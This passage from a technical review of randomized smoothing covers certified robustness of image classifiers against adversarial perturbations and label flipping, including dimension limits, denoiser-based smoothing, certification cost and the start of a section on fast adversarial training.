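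A guaranteed accuracy of 49% was a large advance for a task with 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. But the perturbations are small. One of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each color value by only a third of an intensity level. Certifying larger radii greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. To certify 12% of images at radius 3, the classifier has to misclassify or abstain on more than half of the unaltered ones.

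Certification took 110 seconds per image, so Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images, every hundredth one in the validation set. Certifying all 50,000 would have taken about 64 days on one GPU. The small sample gives the 49% figure a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The possibility of false certificates matters less, since the correction Cohen and colleagues derived for it lowers the figure only to about 48%.

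Ordinary predictions are much faster, because PREDICT only has to identify the winning class. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image. The following results are for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Going from 10,000 copies to 100 raises the abstention rate by 11 percentage points but lowers accuracy by only four, because most of the additional abstentions are on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong. (With 1,000 copies or more, accuracy is slightly higher than the 67% in the previous table, because PREDICT needs only a clear lead over the runner-up, while CERTIFY needs more than half of all votes.)

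### Comparison with convex relaxation

CIFAR-10 images are small enough for both smoothing and the convex relaxation. Wong and colleagues had released three small ResNets trained for ℓ2 perturbations, and Cohen and colleagues measured the largest radius that the convex relaxation could certify for each test image. They then trained a network of the same design on noisy images and smoothed it. The smoothed network could be certified on more images than any of the three ResNets at all but the smallest radii. With a larger base network, smoothing certified more images at every radius.

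The small networks had the same design, so size does not explain the first result. Cohen and colleagues attributed it to over-regularization from training on the convex bound, whereas training on noisy images lets the network use all its capacity. The experiment did not isolate the cause.

Li and colleagues had already found a similar advantage with their looser formula. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, they certified 65.6% of test images with a clean accuracy of 80.5%. They reported 53.0% and 61.2% for the best single network of Wong and colleagues. The network designs differed in this comparison, and Li and colleagues also trained their network to give similar outputs for clean and noisy versions of each image.

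These comparisons favour smoothing in two respects. Its certificates have a small probability of being wrong, while those from convex relaxation are certain. The radii are also all measured in ℓ2, which suits Gaussian noise, while Wong and colleagues had concentrated on ℓ∞ balls. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43. Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 43%, so those images are also certified for the ℓ∞ ball. Wong and colleagues had certified 54% for that ball directly, using a ResNet. The 2018 method still gave the better guarantee for small ℓ∞ perturbations of small images, while smoothing had the advantage for ℓ2 perturbations and for networks too large to analyse.

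### Wrong certificates and forced abstentions

The failure probability α refers to the random noise that CERTIFY draws, not to the choice of perturbation. In at most 0.1% of runs, the draws may produce a radius that is too large. In all other runs, no perturbation shorter than the certified radius can change g(x).

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still have adversarial examples very close to x, and running it once, without noise or voting, gives no guarantee. Every protected prediction therefore takes many passes through the network. The attacker may know the network's weights and the value of σ, but must not be able to predict the noise. Otherwise, the attacker could tailor a perturbation to the noise samples that PREDICT will use.

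Even within the certified radius, an attacker can make the system abstain. The certificate guarantees that class A keeps the largest share of the votes, but the lead may become too small for PREDICT to detect. In the worked example, where the certified radius is about 1.15, a perturbation of length 1.1 could reduce A's share to about 54%. With 100 noisy copies, PREDICT would then abstain more than 99% of the time. An attacker could use this to disable a system that has to respond, such as one that reads road signs.

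Cohen and colleagues pointed out that one could certify a smaller radius, within which A keeps a clear lead. The two-class proof already shows how. To keep A's share above some level q, the perturbation must be shorter than

σ·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q))

With q = 0.75, the radius in the example falls from 1.15 to 0.81. For any perturbation within this smaller radius, PREDICT would return A at least 97% of the time with 100 noisy copies.

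## What dimension does to smoothing certificates

The certified radius σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) does not depend on d, the number of values in an image, but dimension still matters for two reasons. First, the formula gives an ℓ2 radius, and a fixed ℓ2 radius protects less against ℓ∞ perturbations as d grows. Second, the radius is proportional to σ, and the amount of noise a base classifier can tolerate may depend on the size of the image.

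### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

An attacker who may change each of an input's d values by up to r can move the input an ℓ2 distance of r√d, to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius R therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, but no larger one.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ∞ radius that an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
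| ℓ2 radius required to cover 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| ℓ2 radius required to cover 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, smoothing cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ, so covering ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on ImageNet would take a noise level σ of at least 3.2. Cohen and colleagues' classifier already misclassified more than half of the unaltered images at σ = 1.

With Gaussian noise, no proof that uses only the vote shares can avoid the division by √d, because the worst-case half-space may face a corner of the ℓ∞ ball.

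On small images and at small radii, the loss is tolerable. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) combined smoothing at σ = 0.12 with a form of adversarial training. After dividing by √d, it certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. That is well above the 53.9% certified by Wong and colleagues' single network and not far below the 66.04% certified by the MTL-IBP network of 2026.

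### Other shapes of noise

Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 balls because both are round. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms equally well. For ℓ∞, whose ball is a cube, noise drawn uniformly from a cube is an obvious candidate.

Uniform noise performs badly in high dimensions. Suppose each value of a CIFAR-10 image receives uniform noise between −1 and 1, and an attacker raises every value by 2/255. The noisy versions of the original and attacked images fill two cubes that overlap in 99.6% of their width along each axis. Because the image has 3,072 values, the shared fraction of their volume is this overlap raised to the power 3,072, or about six millionths. The votes before the attack therefore provide almost no information about the votes after it. Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation would still overlap by about 71%.

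In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan and colleagues worked out which shape of noise distribution is best for each type of perturbation. If the noise is uniform over a region, a small shift can change a vote share by at most the fraction of the region that moves outside its original boundary. The best region of a given volume keeps this fraction small for every permitted shift. It is a ball for ℓ2 perturbations and a cube for ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. For ℓ∞ perturbations it is a complicated polytope, which a ball approximates well in high dimensions.

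Changing the shape of the noise helped considerably for ℓ1. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% with cube-shaped noise and 40% with the Laplace noise used in earlier work. At a radius of 4, it was 25% with cube-shaped noise and 14% with Laplace. For ℓ2, no shape did better than the Gaussian, and for ℓ∞ the round distributions did best.

### Impossibility results for ℓ∞

Three groups proved in early 2020 that no choice of noise removes the factor of √d. Their assumptions differ.

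Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that draws each value independently from the same distribution. A simple base classifier shows why the radius must shrink. Suppose the distribution is symmetric about zero with standard deviation σ, and the classifier looks only at the average of all the values in the image:

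1. The average of d independent draws has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, it exceeds 7.1σ/√d at most 1% of the time, whatever the distribution.
2. Let the classifier return A whenever the average noise is below 7.1σ/√d. Class A then gets at least 99% of the votes.
3. An attacker who raises every value by slightly more than 7.1σ/√d moves the centre of the noise past this threshold, and A loses its majority.

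No certificate based on a 99% vote share can therefore guarantee an ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise achieves 2.33σ/√d, so a better noise distribution could increase the radius at most about threefold, however large the image.

The same argument works for the other ℓp norms, which add up the p-th powers of the changes and take the p-th root. An ℓp ball of radius r lets the attacker raise every value by r/d^(1/p), so the largest certifiable radius is proportional to

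σ · d^(1/p − 1/2)

For p = 2, the exponent is zero, so the formula does not depend on the dimension d. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/4) for p = 4 and 1/√d for ℓ∞.

Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. Their theorem covers every noise distribution, as long as it is the same for all images and guarantees robustness for every base classifier. Suppose the guarantee holds whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the votes. The proof then has three main steps:

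1. A permitted shift cannot change the noise's probability of landing in any region by more than δ. Otherwise one could build a base classifier from that region whose prediction changes despite a lead above δ.
2. Along any one direction, an interval as long as the shift can therefore hold at most a share δ of the noise. The noise must spread over at least 1/δ such intervals.
3. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains many long shifts at right angles to one another. With two values, (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) are an example. With d values there are at least d/2 of them, each with a length of at least ε√(d/2). The noise has to spread out along all of them, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of these spreads add up.

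The average squared length of the noise must then grow as ε²d², so the variance per value must grow as ε²d. Blum and colleagues removed the noisiest value and repeated the argument to show that 99% of the values need noise this large. They concluded that on large enough images the noise would drown out the content.

The proof shows how fast the required noise grows with dimension, but its constants are loose. For ImageNet perturbations of 8/255, with the top class leading by half the votes, the theorem requires a typical noise level of only about 0.6 per value, while Gaussian noise would need to be about 18. ImageNet classifiers still work at 0.6, so the theorem alone does not rule out useful certificates in this setting.

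Yang and colleagues proved the most general of the three results. It even allows a different noise distribution for every image. They asked two things of a smoothing method:

- **Robustness:** if a class gets clearly more than half of the votes at one image, it keeps at least half at every image within a distance ε.
- **Accuracy:** for any two images at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares at the two.

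Smoothing can provide both robustness and accuracy only if ε is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). The proof treats smoothing as a map that sends each image to a cloud of noisy copies. Robustness means that nearby images have overlapping clouds, and accuracy means that distant images have distinguishable ones. A map with both properties must roughly preserve distances. Under ℓ∞, the sum of d steps of length 1, each changing a different value in the image, still has length 1, but its Euclidean length is √d. Distances between clouds behave enough like Euclidean ones that a map from ℓ∞ must distort distances by a factor of order √d.

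The theorem is stated for two classes, but Yang and colleagues note that it also applies to the usual multi-class certificates, which use only the top two classes.

### A limit for ℓ2

These results leave the ℓ2 radius alone, since the exponent is zero at p = 2. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, derived a limit for ℓ2 as well. It covers all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates it, apart from a tiny correction to pA, as

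radius < (5/√d) × (radius of the ball that contains a share pA of the noise)

Wu and colleagues summarize this as the radius scaling as 1/√d, which is true if the total length of the noise stays fixed. With Gaussian noise, the length grows as σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d and leaves a limit of about 5σ at any dimension. The theorem in effect limits the certified radius to about 9% of the noise's length on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet.

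### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

These limits would matter less if σ could grow with image resolution. Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection about dimension and argued that σ can grow this way. They showed a photograph of a hummingbird at two resolutions, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56.

They also proved a version of this claim. A smoothed classifier for small images can be adapted to images with twice the width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels before classification. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use twice the noise while the base network still receives inputs with the original noise level. The vote shares do not change, so the certified ℓ2 radius doubles.

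However, doubling the width and height also doubles √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. An ImageNet picture is seven times as wide and high as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the small image would become 3.5 on the large one. Both correspond to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The reply thus shows that higher resolution need not make ℓ∞ certificates worse, though this construction does not improve them.

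The construction assumes that the averaged image keeps enough information to classify the original. This is plausible if neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information and the classes differ in overall shape and colour. It fails if the classes differ in fine detail, which averaging destroys. It would also fail for data such as a table of unrelated measurements, where averaging adjacent entries makes no sense.

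Blum and colleagues ran a test of their theory that also bears on this reply. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes. This result agrees with their claim that the radius is proportional to σ/√d, but it also agrees with Cohen and colleagues, because doubling the noise did not ruin the classifier's accuracy. The test is close to the best case for the reply, since enlarging a picture adds pixels without adding detail.

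Results on real high-resolution datasets are less favourable. If averaging worked perfectly, certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 would match certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.25. In Cohen and colleagues' results, it is between 19% and 29% on ImageNet and 61% on CIFAR-10. At double those radii, it is at most 12% on ImageNet, compared with 43% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet's many more classes make it harder even without noise. Still, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also observes that certified ℓ2 radii have not grown on datasets with larger images.

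The impossibility theorems do not settle this question, because none of them accounts for the redundancy of images. Kumar and colleagues bound the radius for a given σ. Blum and colleagues show that the noise on each pixel must grow, but a classifier can average much of that noise away. Yang and colleagues call their accuracy condition very mild, but it is demanding under ℓ∞. It requires two images to remain distinguishable even if they differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, because their ℓ∞ distance is 1. A classifier that averages over blocks gives up this ability, usually with little loss.

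How much σ can grow therefore depends on the data. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension first, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

### Using more than the vote shares

The limits also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares under one noise distribution. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this causes most of the looseness, because the certificate must also hold for base classifiers that are very different from the actual network.

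Their example uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. Suppose the base classifier returns class A everywhere except inside an extremely thin cone with its tip at the input x. The smoothed classifier is then very robust, because hardly any noise lands in the cone. The certificate uses no information about points outside the ball around x, so it must hold even if they all belong to another class. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and a small shift leaves most of it outside the original ball. For an input with 3,072 values and a shift of r/10, the two balls share only about 0.6% of their volume. The certificate can therefore guarantee A at most about 0.6% of the votes at the shifted point, although A actually keeps nearly all of them.

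To find out whether real networks leave similar room for improvement, Ettedgui and colleagues examined three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with uniform noise. They measured the correct class's vote share for each image before and after slightly enlarging the noise ball. If the usual certificate were exact, the share would have to fall. It rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificates for those images were too conservative, though the test does not measure by how much.

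Ettedgui and colleagues address this by probing the base classifier with several noise distributions during certification. The vote still uses the original noise, so clean accuracy does not change. Each additional vote share rules out some of the imaginary worst-case classifiers, so the certificate never gets weaker. The researchers also proved that enough distributions bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case.

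The number of noise distributions required by Ettedgui and colleagues' proof grows exponentially with dimension, because the proof divides the space around the image into a grid of small cubes and probes each one. Even two intervals per value would give 2^3,072 cubes for a CIFAR-10 image. Two noise distributions are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at x, but nobody knows this about a real network. The researchers did not implement the method, and they describe the remaining optimization problem as hard.

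Other methods gather less information and are more practical. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* adds the vote share under just one more noise distribution. A survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), reports a proof that this method can certify an ℓ2 radius proportional to √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant as images grow. This cannot hold for every base classifier, because the radius of Cohen and colleagues is already exact for a linear one, so no further information can increase it. Kolter co-authored another approach, which uses much more information about the base classifier's outputs under noise. Yang and colleagues report that it is 100 times slower than methods that use only the vote shares.

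### Splitting the image and varying the noise

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* proposes dual randomized smoothing, which downsamples an image into two smaller ones with m and n values, where m + n = d, and smooths each separately. Like averaging, the method relies on redundancy in the image. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so each smaller image still shows most of the picture. The upper limit on the ℓ2 radius then falls as 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d. With equal halves, the limit is about 2.8 times as large, but it shrinks at the same rate as d grows.

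Another idea is to choose the noise level σ separately for each image. An image far from any class boundary can tolerate more noise and could receive a larger certificate, while one near a boundary would get less noise and keep its correct label. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník et al., 2021) showed that earlier methods of this kind lacked valid guarantees. The standard theorem assumes the same noise level at the original and perturbed images, but if σ depends on the image, an attacker who perturbs the image also changes σ.

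In high dimensions, even a slight change in σ is easy to detect. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has an almost constant length of about σ√d, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 55.4 when σ = 1 and about 52.7 when σ = 0.95. These lengths differ by nearly four standard deviations, so the two noise distributions hardly overlap even when they have the same centre. A worst-case base classifier could return one class for the longer noise and another for the shorter.

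Súkeník and colleagues proved that σ must therefore vary very slowly from one image to the next, and more slowly in higher dimensions. On an ImageNet image, a 1% difference in σ separates the two clouds of noise by more than five standard deviations.

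## Smoothing around existing and larger models

The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives the largest radius that can be proved from vote shares alone, so most later researchers kept it and looked for base classifiers that win the vote by a larger margin. Some trained the base classifier against attacks on the smoothed classifier. Others put a denoising network in front of an already trained classifier, which let them use much larger models. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 49% in 2019 to over 70%, but certifying an image still requires classifying at least 10,000 noisy copies of it.

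### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with random noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, first altered each training image to mislead the vote and then added the noise. This required an attack on the smoothed classifier. Votes are counts and have no useful gradient, so the attack, SmoothAdv, uses the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. Let F be the probability of the correct class. SmoothAdv uses PGD to find an image x′ within the permitted distance that maximizes

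−log( average over the noise of F(x′ + noise) )

The weak attack that Cohen and colleagues had tried took the logarithm of F, the probability of the correct class, on each noisy copy before averaging. Suppose there are two classes and two candidate perturbations. The first lowers F to 0.4 on every noisy copy, so every vote is wrong. The second lowers F to 0.001 on 30% of the copies but leaves it at 0.99 on the others, so the correct class still wins. The average loss is 0.92 for the first and 2.08 for the second, so the older attack chooses the second, which fails. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and it chooses the first because its average is lower (0.40, compared with 0.69).

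The attack estimates the average from a limited number of noisy copies. With one copy it was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, and adding copies made it stronger, up to about 128. Training used only one to eight because every attack step runs the network on each copy. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, without accounting for the vote, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

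Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2, with the same ResNet-50 and certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5. The new CIFAR-10 classifiers' certified accuracy exceeded the old ones' accuracy under attack. Since accuracy under attack can only overstate robustness, the new classifiers must be more robust, not just easier to certify.

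These gains carried over to small ℓ∞ perturbations. Dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the input dimension, gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. With this conversion, the best CIFAR-10 model certified 68.2% of images at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The MTL-IBP network of 2026 certified slightly fewer, 66.04%, but some of the models from which the best was chosen had additional training data.

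### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

Customers of a commercial image-recognition service cannot retrain its classifier, and the provider may not want to maintain a second, robust version. But smoothing an ordinary network directly hardly works. A standard ResNet-50 smoothed this way had a certified accuracy of only 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration between Microsoft Research and Kolter's group, places a denoiser D before an unchanged classifier f. Each noisy copy of the input passes through D and then f, and f's prediction counts as one vote. Together, D and f form a new base classifier, so the usual certificate applies.

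Earlier defences also cleaned images before classification, but they had to remove the attacker's change, and attackers had broken them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser D only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The majority vote over many noisy copies of the image protects against the attacker.

The researchers trained D with two losses:

- **Mean squared error** measures how far the denoised image D(x + noise) is from the original x.
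- **The stability loss** is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the label it gives the original. Its gradient passes through f to reach D, but only D's weights change.

Neither the squared-error loss nor the stability loss needs human labels. Denoisers trained for stability left strange artifacts in the images but gave more certificates than those trained on squared error. On ImageNet, training for stability from the start took too much computation, so the researchers began with squared error and then fine-tuned for stability.

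The stability loss requires access to the classifier's weights. For classifiers whose weights were unavailable, "Denoised Smoothing" trained the denoiser using other classifiers and relied on it to work with the target classifier too. The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 4% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
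| Denoiser, without access to the classifier | 31% | 12% | 45% | 20% |
| Denoiser, with access | 33% | 14% | 56% | 41% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 59% | 45% |

The retrained network's 52% is slightly above the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported. With access to the classifier, certified accuracy without retraining was only three or four percentage points lower than with retraining on CIFAR-10, but 19 to 25 points lower on ImageNet.

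Salman and colleagues also tested the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai on 100 ImageNet pictures, counting each service's top label as its vote. The denoisers improved certification for all four services, although the researchers knew nothing about the underlying models. They sent only 100 noisy copies of each picture to limit the expense. With so few copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.38 at the usual failure probability of 0.1% and their noise level of σ = 0.25. The certificate also no longer holds if the provider changes its model.

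### Diffusion models as denoisers

Better denoisers soon became available from image generation. A diffusion model generates pictures by reversing a process that gradually turns images into noise. In training, it receives a mixture

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and learns to recover the image x. The factor α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps of the process.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a published diffusion model as the denoiser. The team included Rice, Sun and Kolter from Carnegie Mellon. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, but multiplying x + σ·noise by √α produces the mixture above if

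σ² = (1 − α)/α

The procedure for each noisy copy is therefore:

1. Find the diffusion step whose α satisfies this equation.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √α and run the diffusion model once to estimate the original image.
3. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

Diffusion models represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the usual scale of 0 to 1, so σ doubles. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1, which corresponds to α = 1/2.

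A diffusion model normally takes hundreds of steps to generate an image, but a single step worked better here. It produces a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The usual repeated steps add fresh noise each time, and the model fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. A sampler that adds no fresh noise improved on the single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

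On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%, and the best result since then had been 57%. The new method required no training. But at radius 3 it certified only 13.1%, while the best specially trained classifiers exceeded 20%. The researchers suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model "hallucinates" features of the wrong class.

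The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, together about 34 times as many as ResNet-50. The classifier was also trained on more data than ImageNet contains, and its quality accounts for part of the gain. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a classifier that was 81% accurate on clean images instead of 88.6%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 61.0%.

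Diffusion models may be better denoisers because they train on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 only on noise of σ = 0.5, and a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the images this model denoised at that level. Accuracy was 72.3% with a model trained on the full range of noise.

### Covariate shift

Even a good denoiser gives the classifier images unlike those it learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced this to errors in the estimated noise. Subtracting the estimate from the noisy image leaves

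x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise)

so the same error does more damage at higher noise levels. Statisticians call such a change in a model's inputs a covariate shift.

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on denoised images. Carlini and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, this raised the certified accuracy of a network trained without additional data from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5. A larger classifier trained with additional data, but not on denoised images, did about as well.

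Two later groups disagree about which denoised images to train on. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, exclude hallucinated images, which have lost their original content, because training on them teaches the classifier wrong associations. They treat an image as hallucinated if the classifier no longer recognizes it, so they also exclude images that are just hard to classify. They adjust about 1% of the classifier's parameters. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead use gradients to search for noise that makes the denoised image as misleading as possible, and train on the result.

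Both methods improved certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, however, Jang and colleagues' adversarial training failed without the filter, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 11%, close to guessing. Their attack changes the denoised image directly, while Hedayatnia and colleagues' attack changes the noise before denoising. This may be why Hedayatnia and colleagues' method doesn't need a filter, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

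The following table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The clean accuracy is that of the classifier used at radius 0.5.

| Method | Test images | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 500 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 500 | 65% | 56% | 45% | 28% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | 1,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
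| Filtered fine-tuning (Jang and colleagues, 2024) | 1,000 | 81.1% | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The last row has the highest figures, but its margin of error is about nine percentage points because only 100 images were tested, so it is not clear that this method is better than filtered fine-tuning. The improvement from fine-tuning at radius 2 is much larger than the sampling error. Jang and colleagues achieved it with a classifier of 87 million parameters, less than a third the size of the one Carlini and colleagues used.

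Published results can also depend heavily on the base classifier. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of noise and voting after denoising and reported 53.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5. When Lei and colleagues ran the method with a different base classifier, they measured at most 28.2%.

### How many forward passes a certificate takes

Lei and colleagues give 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies per image as typical, and with a diffusion denoiser each copy passes through two networks. They timed several methods on the same type of graphics card:

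| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% |
| DensePure (repeated denoising and voting) | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% |
| Combined model of Lei and colleagues | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% |
| The same model | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0% |

The combined model first learns to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then learns to classify noisy images in a single pass, without producing a denoised picture. Using ten times as many copies raised its certified accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

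Most attempts to further reduce the number of passes weaken the guarantee. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a second network to predict the vote counts, which made certification on CIFAR-10 about 600 times faster. Its predictions can be too high, so the resulting radius is an estimate rather than a certificate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, so its results depend on the accuracy of that approximation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* needs one forward pass to decide whether to approve an image. Its guarantee limits the average error rate over many images, so an individual approved image may still be vulnerable. *RRISE* (2026) describes more cautious methods that use fewer copies for easy images but still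 rely on sampling.

Hu and colleagues, whose Lipschitz networks need only one pass, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where guarantees must be absolute. They add that lowering this chance takes many more noisy copies of the input, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the failure probability. If the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies lowers the failure probability from 0.1% to one in a million for the same radius.

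### Certificates against flipped training labels

For a simple enough model, one can bound the vote shares without sampling. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) did this for attacks on training data, such as a spammer marking spam as harmless so that a filter learns to let it through.

Rosenfeld, Kolter and their co-authors treated the whole process of training a model and classifying one test image as the base classifier. The noise flips each training label with probability q, and the vote is over the models that result. If the winning class has vote share p, an attacker who flips r labels cannot change the result as long as

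r ≤ log( 1/(4p(1 − p)) ) / ( 2(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q) )

This inequality compares the distributions of noisy labels with and without the attack. Each label the attacker flips increases the difference between them by the same amount.

Sampling would be almost useless here, even if retraining took no time. With q = 0.1, a unanimous vote of 100,000 models would certify only two flips. Certifying ten flips would require proving that the other class's vote share is below about 10⁻¹⁶.

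Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained such proofs by restricting the model to least-squares regression on fixed image features. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, its score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels,

a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

and it predicts class 1 if the score is at least 1/2. The weights aᵢ do not depend on the labels, so flipping labels requires no retraining. Because the flips are independent, a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that the score falls on the wrong side of 1/2:

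P(score ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(t/2) · (the product over i of the average of e^(−t·aᵢ·yᵢ))

Every positive t gives a valid bound, and a short numerical search finds the best one. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, unlike those of ordinary smoothing, and takes little more computation than a normal prediction. It was the first certificate for individual predictions against an attack on training data.

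The features must come from a source that the attacker's labels cannot influence. For a task with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, the researchers took them from an ImageNet network trained without images of either animal. An attacker who chose which training labels to flip separately for each test image could change an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of test images with 23 flips or fewer. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. On CIFAR-10, with features learned without labels, certified accuracy was 50% at up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

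## Cheap adversarial training and two kinds of overfitting

Adversarial training gives no certificates, but practitioners seem to prefer it to provable defences, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). The method gives higher accuracy under known attacks, works for large networks, and, unlike smoothing, does not slow prediction.

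The main drawback of adversarial training was its training time. In January 2020, Kolter's group cut this from days to minutes on CIFAR-10 by training with a much weaker attack than PGD. The group also described catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure that had made this attack look useless for training. A month later, it described robust overfitting, a slower failure that also affects training with strong attacks.

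### The cost of PGD training

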